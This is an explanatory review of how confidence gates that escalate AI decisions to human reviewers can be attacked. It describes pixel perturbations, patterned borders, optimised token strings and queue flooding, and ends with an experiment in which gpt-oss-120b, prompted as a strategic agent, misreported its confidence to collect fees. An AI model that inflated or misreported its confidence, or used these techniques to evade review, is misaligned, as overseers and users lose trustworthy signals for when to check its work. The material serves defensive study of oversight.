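The most thorough test so far is on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B). The attacker had white-box access and could change each colour value in the picture by at most eight of the 256 brightness levels. Every character of the model's answer had to stay the same. The researchers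 saved each altered picture as an ordinary image, had the model answer again, and discarded the 41 cases in 12,000 where the answer had changed.

For each model they took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of which the model had answered correctly. They tested seven confidence scores:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- two probes on the model's internal state, one that reads it at the end of the question and one at the end of the answer;
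- two scores based on how well that state withstands small disturbances;
- two scores meant as defences, one that combines several signals and one that ties the probe to the answer.

In each of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the median AUROC of seven confidence scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs fell below 0.5.

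A real attacker often won't know which answers are right, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses, treating the model's confident answers as right and its unsure ones as wrong. They could test this fairly on only the two plain probes, whose median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

For example, suppose the insurer's model decides four claims correctly and four wrongly, and the attacker can lower a high confidence score by 0.30 or raise a low one by 0.15, to a maximum of 0.99.

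| Claim | Decision | Before | Attacker knows which are right | Attacker guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | right | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.81 | 0 | 0.31 |

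Pairing each right decision with each wrong one gives 16 pairs, and before the attack the right decision has the higher score in 13 of them. An attacker who knows which decisions are right can give the wrong decision the higher score in all 16. An attacker who guesses mistakenly lowers the score for claim 3, where the decision is wrong, and raises the score for claim 6, where it is right. Even so, the right decision then scores higher in only five pairs. With a threshold of 0.95, the gate accepts the decisions on claims 1 and 2 before the attack, and both are right. It accepts the wrong decisions on claims 3 and 5 after the informed attack, and only the wrong decision on claim 5 after the guessing attack.

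### How the confidence can move when the answer doesn't

A model that always writes its most probable token will write the same answer whether that token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so an attacker can change token probabilities considerably without changing the answer. To check whether the attack worked only because it could make such large changes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay close to their original values. They allowed a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.2, where zero means the distributions are identical.

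For the probe that reads the end of the answer, 62% of the fall in AUROC remained on average. For Gemma, between 83% and 93% remained, even though answers sampled from the attacked model by then differed from the originals no more than two ordinary samples differ from each other. With a limit of 0.05, the average share fell to 36%. So part of the effect comes from the token probabilities, but a probe's score can also change a lot while the model behaves almost exactly as before.

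The one result that stayed above 0.5 was for the answer-tied probe, with Molmo on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. To explain it, the researchers split the pairs of right and wrong answers into those where both answers have the same wording and those where they differ. If $w$ is the share of pairs with the same wording, the AUROC after the attack is

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

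For Molmo, the AUROC after the attack is 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467, or 0.52. For InternVL on the same benchmark, $w$ was almost as large, but the attack could make the scores overlap in 99.8% of the same-wording pairs, compared with 36% for Molmo, and $A_{\text{same}}$ fell to 0.002. Molmo's probe was hard to move, but it performed poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.67 before the attack, and 0.52 is indistinguishable from chance.

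Results were more encouraging for long answers. When the models wrote out their reasoning, or in Molmo's case just wrote longer answers, the two plain probes kept AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. On Molmo and Gemma they fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, and token probabilities fell below 0.5 on all four models. Model size, architecture and usual answer length did not explain why the probes did better on some models than on others.

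### What happened to the gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then built a confidence gate on the score that combines several signals. They set its threshold so that, without an attack, it accepted 10% of wrong answers, and they kept that threshold during the attacks. The table shows the share of wrong answers that an attack moved from withheld to accepted, with ranges across the three benchmarks.

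| Model | Attack aimed at token probabilities | Attack aimed at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 43–85% | 62–89% |
| Molmo2-4B | 11–40% | 37–51% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34–75% | 58–78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4–10% | 22–48% |

The highest figure for an attack not aimed at the gate is 84.8%, for InternVL on the yes-or-no questions. Gemma's gate looks quite safe in the first column but much less safe in the second, which is another reason to distrust tests in which the attacker ignores the gate.

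The researchers also compared the gate with having no gate, after adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong. Under the attack on token probabilities, the answers the gate accepted were less accurate than the model's answers overall in eight of the twelve combinations. Under the attack aimed at the gate, they were less accurate in all twelve. Some differences were small. On one benchmark, InternVL's accepted answers were 78.6% accurate, compared with 79.8% for all its answers.

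The answers a gate accepts can be less accurate than the model's answers overall and still contain fewer errors in total, because the gate accepts only some of them. Whether it is worse than having no gate depends on the costs of errors and review. InternVL is normally wrong on 105 of every 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The published rates imply that, without an attack, the gate accepts about 270 of the 1,000 answers, ten or eleven of them wrong. The attack on token probabilities hardly changes the number accepted, which is between 260 and 290, but 90 to 100 of those answers are wrong. At the insurer's prices, and assuming reviewers make no mistakes, the total cost is about 9,400 euros without an attack and about 26,000 euros with one. Accepting every answer would cost 21,000 euros, so the attacked gate is worse than no gate.

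Two obvious remedies failed in the same study. Probes trained to resist the attack lost much of their ability to spot errors, and a separate checking model worked only while the attacker had no access to it.

### Who could carry out such an attack?

The attacker in the vision-language study has a copy of the model, control over the exact picture it receives, and time to compute a separate alteration for every picture. A fraudulent claimant could have all three if the insurer uses a model that anybody can download and passes photographs to it unchanged. He would want to raise the model's confidence, so the relevant figures for him are the shares of wrong answers that got past the gate. Bringing the AUROC close to zero requires altering everyone's pictures, to raise confidence in wrong answers and lower it in correct ones. An employee could do that, as could a supplier of the upload software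 or a hacker who has broken into the software. Such a person could also tamper with the decisions directly, but changes to the answers are easier to notice.

A model that the insurer keeps to itself is harder to attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested pictures made to attack one model on the other three. The pictures lowered the AUROC of the token probabilities by 0.44 to 0.76 on the original model, but by at most 0.05 on the others. A single alteration applied to every picture had no more effect than random noise of the same size. These results are only partly reassuring, because each picture was made to attack one model. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten substitute networks together and did considerable damage to image classifiers of other designs. Obadinma and colleagues used just one substitute and lowered a different classifier's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.73.

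An attacker who can see the confidence scores doesn't need a copy of the model. On CIFAR-100, an attack without a copy took 42 queries per picture. The insurer's claimants don't see the scores, but if the insurer rents a standard service that returns them, a fraudster may be able to rent the same service and practise on it. Nobody in these studies tried that on a commercial service.

Many websites and apps compress photographs when people upload them, which weakens the attack. In the vision-language study, strong JPEG compression cut the range over which the attacker could move one probe's score by between a quarter and nearly two thirds. It also changed between 3% and 36% of the models' answers, which is a serious drawback for a partial defence. The attacker hadn't prepared for compression, and one who had would probably keep more of the effect.

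Some of the alterations were visible on close inspection. On average, the alterations changed a picture about as much as cropping two pixels from its edge and resizing it. Their visibility matters little when a confidence threshold decides which pictures go to human review, because nobody looks at the pictures that pass.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test their attack on scores that compare several sampled answers to the same question. An attacker would have to influence several answers at once to change such a score. It is still an open question whether that makes these scores harder to manipulate.

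## What happens after escalation, and can an attacker flood the reviewers?

When the gate sends a manipulated claim to human review, the reviewer still has to catch it. Suppose a fraudster has added faint pixel noise to a photograph of an undamaged car. The noise fools the model, but the reviewer sees an undamaged car and refuses the claim in seconds. If the fraudster has instead staged the damage, or used an image generator to add a convincing dent, the reviewer also sees damage and needs other evidence to catch the fraud, such as repair records or an older photograph of the car.

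If the gate withholds a share $w$ of the manipulated claims and reviewers catch a share $r$ of those, the insurer stops a share $wr$ of all manipulated claims. In the earlier example, the gate withheld 12 of 20 manipulated claims from attackers who ignored it. If the manipulations are pixel noise and reviewers catch 95% of those withheld, the insurer stops 11.4 of the 20 on average. If they are good forgeries and reviewers catch a third of those withheld, the insurer stops four and pays the other 16, although the gate's missed manipulation rate is 40% in both cases.

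The experiments below tested people on genuine cases that are hard for a model. They show how well reviewers judge such cases, but not how well they spot forgeries.

### When the model says nothing

Simulations of a gate usually assume that people decide an escalated case as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, taken from real patients, and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

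One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other group, of 134, saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of all the wrong scores and a few right ones, since a real gate would also withhold some right answers. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the gate withheld from the second group or would have withheld from the first.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
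| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that clinicians took a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and two among those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise.

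An insurer could run into the same problem if its model assessed several items of damage in one claim and escalated only some of them. The reviewer might pay less attention to the items with no prediction.

### Should reviewers see the model's answer?

If a gate escalates the whole case, the operator has to decide what to tell the reviewer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. They chose the photographs from those a gate had deferred, so that the model was wrong about half of them.

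Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers think this notice made people concentrate harder. Seeing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs the model had got wrong, people did no better than a coin toss. When they saw its wrong prediction without being told that it had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time.

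Volunteers who label the whole collection of wildlife photographs are right about 96% of the time. Comparing the study's participants with these volunteers exaggerates the difficulty of escalated cases, because the participants were newcomers and the researchers had picked so many photographs that the model mislabeled. Still, people and models tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, so an insurer that tests its reviewers on ordinary claims will probably overestimate their accuracy on escalated ones.

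Reviewer accuracy affects the threshold. The insurer's threshold was 0.90 with reviewers who are right 95% of the time, but it falls to 0.57 if they are right about only 62% of escalated claims. Most reviews would then cost more than they save.

Seeing the model's answers can also help reviewers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, including 76 it had got wrong. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

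A third option is to show reviewers the evidence but hide the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who check facts in AI-written text. Dividing the work by the AI's confidence gave better results than either people or the AI alone. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its label, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and quotations, they were better at judging when to trust it.

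The insurer has another reason to hide the prediction from the reviewer. If an attacker has successfully manipulated a claim, the prediction is the answer the attacker wanted, and showing it would suggest that answer to the reviewer. The policy record and earlier photographs are harder for the attacker to influence.

### How common is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A review screen that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse would therefore encourage reviewers to approve.

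The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object before seeing any advice, then switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of instances in one group and 3.9% in the other.

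Wrong predictions may mislead the insurer's reviewers even though they are experts at their job. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were also experts, and their accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw mostly wrong predictions. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the prediction may help, but the military study did not compare this with showing the prediction first.

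### Why reviewers miss rare frauds

In the earlier example, only 1.2% of the claims in the review queue were manipulated. People often miss things that rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the insurer's reviewers missed 30% of the 12 manipulated claims in their queue, they would catch 8.4, or 42% of the original 20.

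Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of targets that a person reports, $F$ the share of other images in which the person wrongly reports one, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

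$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the person is to report a target. When targets became rare, sensitivity stayed about the same on average, but the criterion rose sharply.

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity is 3. If the reviewer misses 7% of frauds, the formula implies that they wrongly suspect 6.4% of honest claims, or about 64 of the 998 in the queue. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who misses 30% of frauds wrongly suspects only about seven. The second reviewer looks far more accurate on most days, so judging reviewers by ordinary performance figures would reward reluctance to suspect claims, which lets more frauds through.

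Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average effect may be too high. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to lapses of attention.

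Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, and revealing the T after each answer, helped the students find more of the real ones.

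When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the real one. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. The insurer could likewise plant known frauds in its queue, but this would probably do little to help reviewers catch a kind of forgery that nobody has yet identified.

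### A queue with room for 1,200 claims

The insurer's gate sends 1,010 claims a day to reviewers, who can handle 1,200. Now suppose an attacker makes the model unsure about 500 claims a day that would otherwise have skipped review. The reviewers receive 1,510 claims and finish 1,200, so the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B(t) = (1{,}510 - 1{,}200)\,t = 310\,t.$$

After ten days, 3,100 claims are waiting, and a new claim waits about two and a half days for review. If the attack then stops, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 190 claims a day, which is their spare capacity on an ordinary day, so clearing it takes more than 16 days.

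The insurer could relieve the reviewers by lowering its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. In the earlier table, the 0.90 threshold sent 499 honest claims and nine manipulated ones to review. If the 500 forced escalations still score below 0.90, the queue would receive 1,008 claims a day, and the reviewers could keep up.

However, 499 honest claims would now skip review. If the AI gets 7.5% of them wrong, as in the earlier example of claims in this range, the errors would cost about 7,500 euros, while reviewing the claims would cost 5,000 euros. Three more of the 20 manipulated claims would also get paid. An attacker could therefore flood the queue with harmless claims to help fraudulent ones get through.

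Automating one stage of review can add work at another. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that using AI to sort mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second of two human readers with an algorithm may save less, because it can leave more disagreements for somebody to settle in arbitration.

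### How the best threshold depends on the queue

The usual cost rule assigns every review the same cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for waiting. In its model, a language model answers a stream of queries, each with one of $K$ confidence levels. Accepting a wrong answer costs $c_e$, sending a query to an expert costs $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each query in the queue costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round until an expert handles it. The queue has a fixed capacity.

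The best policy escalates a query when the probability $h$ that the answer is right satisfies

$$h < 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

where $b$ is the number of queries already waiting. $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more, including the delay it causes to others. Without waiting costs, $M$ is simply the price of a review, and the formula gives the same threshold as before.

In their experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a query in any round. For the last round, the model's definitions give

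$$M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35} - 1\right).$$

| Queries already waiting | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.09 |
| 8 (queue full) | escalation impossible |

If waiting carried no penalty, the threshold would be 0.75. When one place is left for review, the system should escalate only answers that are almost certainly wrong.

The insurer can make a similar estimate. Suppose each day that a claim waits costs the insurer one euro in complaints and phone calls. Once the attack is over and the backlog is 3,100 claims, sending one more claim to review makes the queue one claim longer for about 16 days, regardless of which claim waits. This delay raises the cost of the review from 10 euros to about 26, so the best threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.87. It would fall slightly less in practice, because a lower threshold also clears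 the backlog sooner.

Saketos and colleagues also consider the case where the model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown. The system can estimate it only from the queries it escalates, after an expert has answered them. If it starts accepting predictions at a confidence level without review too early, it stops getting the reviews that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, which makes it escalate more when there are few reviews.

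The paper tested this with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the paper's algorithm.

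The model assumes that experts are always right and that queries come from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't account for attackers. A system that learns this way might be open to a new attack. If someone pushes hundreds of honest, correctly decided claims into the low-confidence range, reviewers will confirm the AI's decisions, and the system will learn that low-confidence decisions are usually right. It would then start accepting low-confidence claims, including fraudulent ones.

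### Making a cheap model unsure on purpose

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that forcing escalation is practical in cascades of models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The attacker wants the strong model's better answers at the operator's expense.

The attack shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border 16 pixels wide, about 14% of the image's area. The attacker computes the border once and can put it around any picture:

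1. Give the weak model a set of ordinary pictures and record the raw scores behind each token of its answers.
2. Divide those scores by a temperature of 3 or 4, as in temperature scaling, to get flatter probabilities.
3. Adjust the border until the weak model's probabilities on the bordered pictures come close to the flatter ones.

The attacker needs access to the weak model's raw scores but doesn't have to know the threshold or which confidence score the cascade uses. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three confidence scores, using the small Gemma model and university-level questions. The attack lowered the probability of the answer token from 0.87 to 0.04, a score based on the probability of the whole response from 0.86 to 0.49, and agreement among sampled responses from 0.55 to 0.30. So an attacker can at least lower agreement scores, which were not tested with the vision-language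 attack in the last section.

Under attack, nearly every query went to the strong model at most of the thresholds tested. On one benchmark of only 117 questions, with a threshold that normally deferred 10% of queries, the Gemma cascade's accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. An attack border made for one set of questions also worked on two others. JPEG compression weakened the attack more than the other simple defences did, but did not restore normal routing.

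### Pushing cases in both directions

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked text cascades in which a weak model answers first and a separate small language model decides whether that answer is good enough. They ended each query with a string of tokens optimised to mislead both models. The attacker chooses whether queries should stop at the weak model or go on to the strong one. The table shows the results for a two-model cascade on a news-headline task.

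| Attack | Accuracy | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.4 |
| Stop queries at the weak model | 23% | 7.3 |
| Send queries to the strong model | 63% | 22.5 |

The first attack resembles a fraud that escapes review, because the weak model gives a wrong answer and the checker approves it. It even lowers the operator's bill. The second resembles flooding the reviewers, but it also lowers accuracy because the added text causes the strong model to make errors too.

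Across all the tests, the largest fall in accuracy was 84.6% and the largest rise in token cost was 148.9%, both from attacks with full access to the cascade. These are relative changes, so a fall from 78% to 12% would count as 84.6%. When Sun and colleagues reused a string made for one cascade on another built from commercial models, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 76.0%.

Filters helped only partly. On the headlines task, the best of three filters raised accuracy under the first attack from 23% to 50%. Another filter, at its strictest setting, stopped about 79% of these attacks but interfered with 46% of normal queries. The insurer's own gate involves a similar trade-off.

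A router chooses a model before any model has answered, usually by estimating how hard the query is. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found short strings that make almost any query look hard. Their search starts with ten identical tokens. It then picks a random position, tries 32 replacements there and keeps the best, repeating these steps up to 100 times. This took less than ten minutes for most of the four routers. The attack raised the share of queries sent to the strong model from between 43% and 81% to between 88% and 100%, depending on the router and benchmark. Telling the router to treat a query as complex did not work well.

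The strings were gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text could catch them, but the researchers also made natural-looking strings that worked. They suggest watching for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often.

### From stronger models to human reviewers

All of these attacks escalate queries to a model, and none of the three studies measured the effect on human reviewers. The same attacks can still trigger human review, because the gate compares a confidence score with a threshold in the same way whether it escalates to a model or a person. If a patterned border makes the insurer's model unsure, the claim goes to a reviewer. The attacker can also reuse one border on every photograph, while the insurer pays 10 euros for each review.

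An operator can usually rent more computing power within minutes, so a flood of queries to a strong model mainly raises the bill. The insurer can't hire trained reviewers that fast, so its customers wait. A person may also recognise the attack more easily than a strong model does. A patterned border or a line of gibberish is easy to see, and after the first fifty such claims, a supervisor could put the rest in a separate queue. An attacker who wants to occupy reviewers for longer would need subtler alterations, such as the faint pixel changes in the last section, which lowered confidence more easily than they raised it.

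Forced escalation gets the user of a cascade a better answer, but it gets an ordinary claimant a delay. The likely attackers are therefore people who gain from the congestion, such as an extortionist or a fraud ring that hopes for a lower threshold. They would also need to file 500 claims a day, and each claim needs a policy. A service that lets anyone open a free account, such as a social network that reviews reported posts, would be much easier to flood.

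The accuracy figures don't carry over to human review. Unlike a strong model, people can get tired by the end of a long queue, and the 90% accuracy of the attacked Gemma cascade doesn't measure how well people would judge the same pictures.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for systems it classes as high-risk to be overseen by people who can understand, override and stop them, and who remain aware of automation bias.

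*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these regimes all rely on human oversight, and asks what conditions the human must meet for that safeguard to be real. It cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. A reviewer who mostly repeats the model's answer gives the customer little protection, even if the insurer can show that a person looked at every escalated claim.

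A confidence gate escalates claims that the model is unsure about, whereas the right to human intervention under Article 22 belongs to people whose claims the system decided alone. A customer whose claim the model refused with a confidence of 0.99 may therefore be entitled to a reviewer, and such requests join the same queue at any threshold. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system keeps its own answer when the queue is full, but an insurer would still have to find a reviewer for a customer who has a right to human intervention.

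## Can the model or its owner distort the score?

The attackers described so far all work from outside, by changing the model's input. The firm that trains and runs the model could also distort the score, without anyone tampering with a photograph. If a supplier charges the insurer for each claim that its model settles without review, it earns more from a score of 0.96 than from one of 0.94.

### An agent that earns a fee for each task

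*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a person who can hand tasks to an AI agent. One of its examples is a software engineer with a coding agent. Suppose a working feature is worth 200 euros to her, writing it herself costs her 100 euros of effort, and the agent charges 20 euros whether or not its code works. The agent reports its chance of success on each task, and she decides who does it.

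Let $r$ be the value of the finished task, $e$ the cost of her own effort, $c$ the agent's fee and $p$ the agent's chance of success. Doing the work herself brings her $r - e$, and delegating brings $rp - c$ on average. Delegating is better when

$$rp - c > r - e, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}.$$

At these prices the cut-off is 1 − 80/200 = 0.60. If the agent charged 60 euros, it would be 0.80. This is the insurer's cost rule, with the value of the task replacing the cost of an error and the engineer's saving replacing the cost of a review.

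The game lasts two rounds. Each task is either easy for the agent, with a success rate of 0.85, or hard, with a success rate of 0.15, and only the agent knows which. An honest agent reports the true success rate, while a strategic agent reports whichever rate earns it more in fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able agents find 20% easy. The engineer sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates the task.

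### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, which means that if everybody expected it, a strategic agent would gain by departing from it. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the engineer believes every report. She delegates at 0.85 and does the work herself at 0.15.
2. A task that really is easy still fails 15% of the time, whoever the agent is. She therefore puts any failure after a high report down to bad luck.
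3. A strategic agent with a hard task can now report 0.85, collect the fee and probably fail, with no harm to its reputation. Reporting 0.15 would earn it nothing.
4. Strategic agents therefore bluff, and the engineer was wrong to believe every report.

Once she expects bluffing, a failure counts against the agent. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. If strategic agents bluff on every hard task, a report of 0.85 means a real chance of success of about 0.62, so she still delegates. If the task then fails and the agent reports 0.85 again, she puts the chance of success at only about 0.45 and stops delegating. A bluff on a hard task therefore earns the agent one fee now but has a 0.85 probability of losing it the next one. An agent that puts more than 46% of its weight on the current fee will bluff every time.

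A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing altogether, because failures would then look like bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty.

Trust makes this worse, because an agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

### When an agent understates its chances

A low report also protects the agent from a visible failure, because the engineer learns nothing about tasks she keeps. But if she delegates only after high reports, this protection is not enough to make a strategic agent hide an easy task, because it would lose the fee. Understating benefits the agent only if she treats a low report as at least as strong a sign of an easy task as a high report.

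Let $h$ be the probability that the agent is honest, and let a strategic agent report high on a share $s_e$ of easy tasks and $s_h$ of hard ones. An easy task leads to a low report with probability $(1-h)(1-s_e)$, and a hard one with probability $h + (1-h)(1-s_h)$. The first is at least as large as the second when

$$s_h - s_e \ge \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The left-hand side can't exceed 1, so $h$, the share of honest agents, can't exceed one half. If 30% of agents are honest, the strategic ones would have to, for example, understate their confidence on every easy task and overstate it on at least 43% of the hard ones. The engineer would then take high confidence as a sign of a hard task, and strategic agents would have an incentive to keep reporting that way. Arghal and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist.

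### What a language model reported

The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. They told it the true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, and let it report either figure, so a false report could not be an estimation error. They ran 40 trials for each of 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee.

The model reported 0.85 on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in the 16 combinations where always bluffing is the only equilibrium. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing suggest that it undervalued bluffing. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average, and it also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

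A second test used real mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chances. It answered each question twice, once in the game and once without any mention of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Right answers among those stated at 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

With a confidence gate at 0.90, the error rate among accepted answers would have doubled, from 13% when the model answered plainly to 26% in the game. Part of the rise comes from worse answers, and the researchers could not establish why the game made them worse. The confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9 in the game.

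### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues used the measured bluffing rates in the game's formulas to calculate how much the bluffing harms the user. An honest agent would make her better off than having no agent, but she loses 68% of that gain if she takes the model's reports at face value. Lost information accounts for 71% of this loss, and she couldn't recover that part even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs. The calculation assumes that the agent bluffs on every hard task in the second round, which the experiment did not measure.

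Knowing the bluffing rate may not help the engineer. Suppose a strategic agent sees 100 tasks, half of them easy, and bluffs at the measured rates. It reports 0.85 on 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones, and would succeed on 59.5% of those 77, just under the engineer's cut-off of 0.60. If she believes the reports, she does slightly worse than if she had done everything herself. If she knows about the bluffing, she does everything herself. An honest agent would have earned her an extra 50 euros on each of the 50 easy tasks, or 2,500 euros in total. She misses out on that money in both cases because she can't tell from the reports which of the 77 tasks are easy.

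### Would a deployed model do this?

The experiment doesn't show how often models misreport their confidence in ordinary use. The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. A model that misreports its confidence under those instructions is largely doing as it was told. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback led models to manipulate or flatter users. They suggest that a similar incentive could arise unintentionally, but they did not train a model to test this.

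The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt's wording. Across five prompts tested on the same 100 combinations, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the headline figure comes from the prompt with the least bluffing. With an even barer prompt that didn't say what the user wanted, the model often treated a dishonest agent as one that reports the opposite of the truth. All of these results come from one model.

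The result still matters for a review threshold that relies on a percentage stated by the model. Calibration training teaches a model to estimate its chances, but this model had the exact figure and misreported it. An operator can avoid relying on the model's stated figure by reading token probabilities or training a separate model to predict errors. But the supplier also controls those scores and may have reasons to change them.

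### Making chosen customers look uncertain

Some firms would gain from a low confidence score. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to keep out certain applicants without refusing them. It lowers the model's confidence in its predictions about them, so their applications fall below the threshold and go to a slow review with burdensome requirements, and many give up. The regulator sees few refusals, and the lender can say it was being careful. The predictions stay correct, so the lender still knows who would repay, and an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong.

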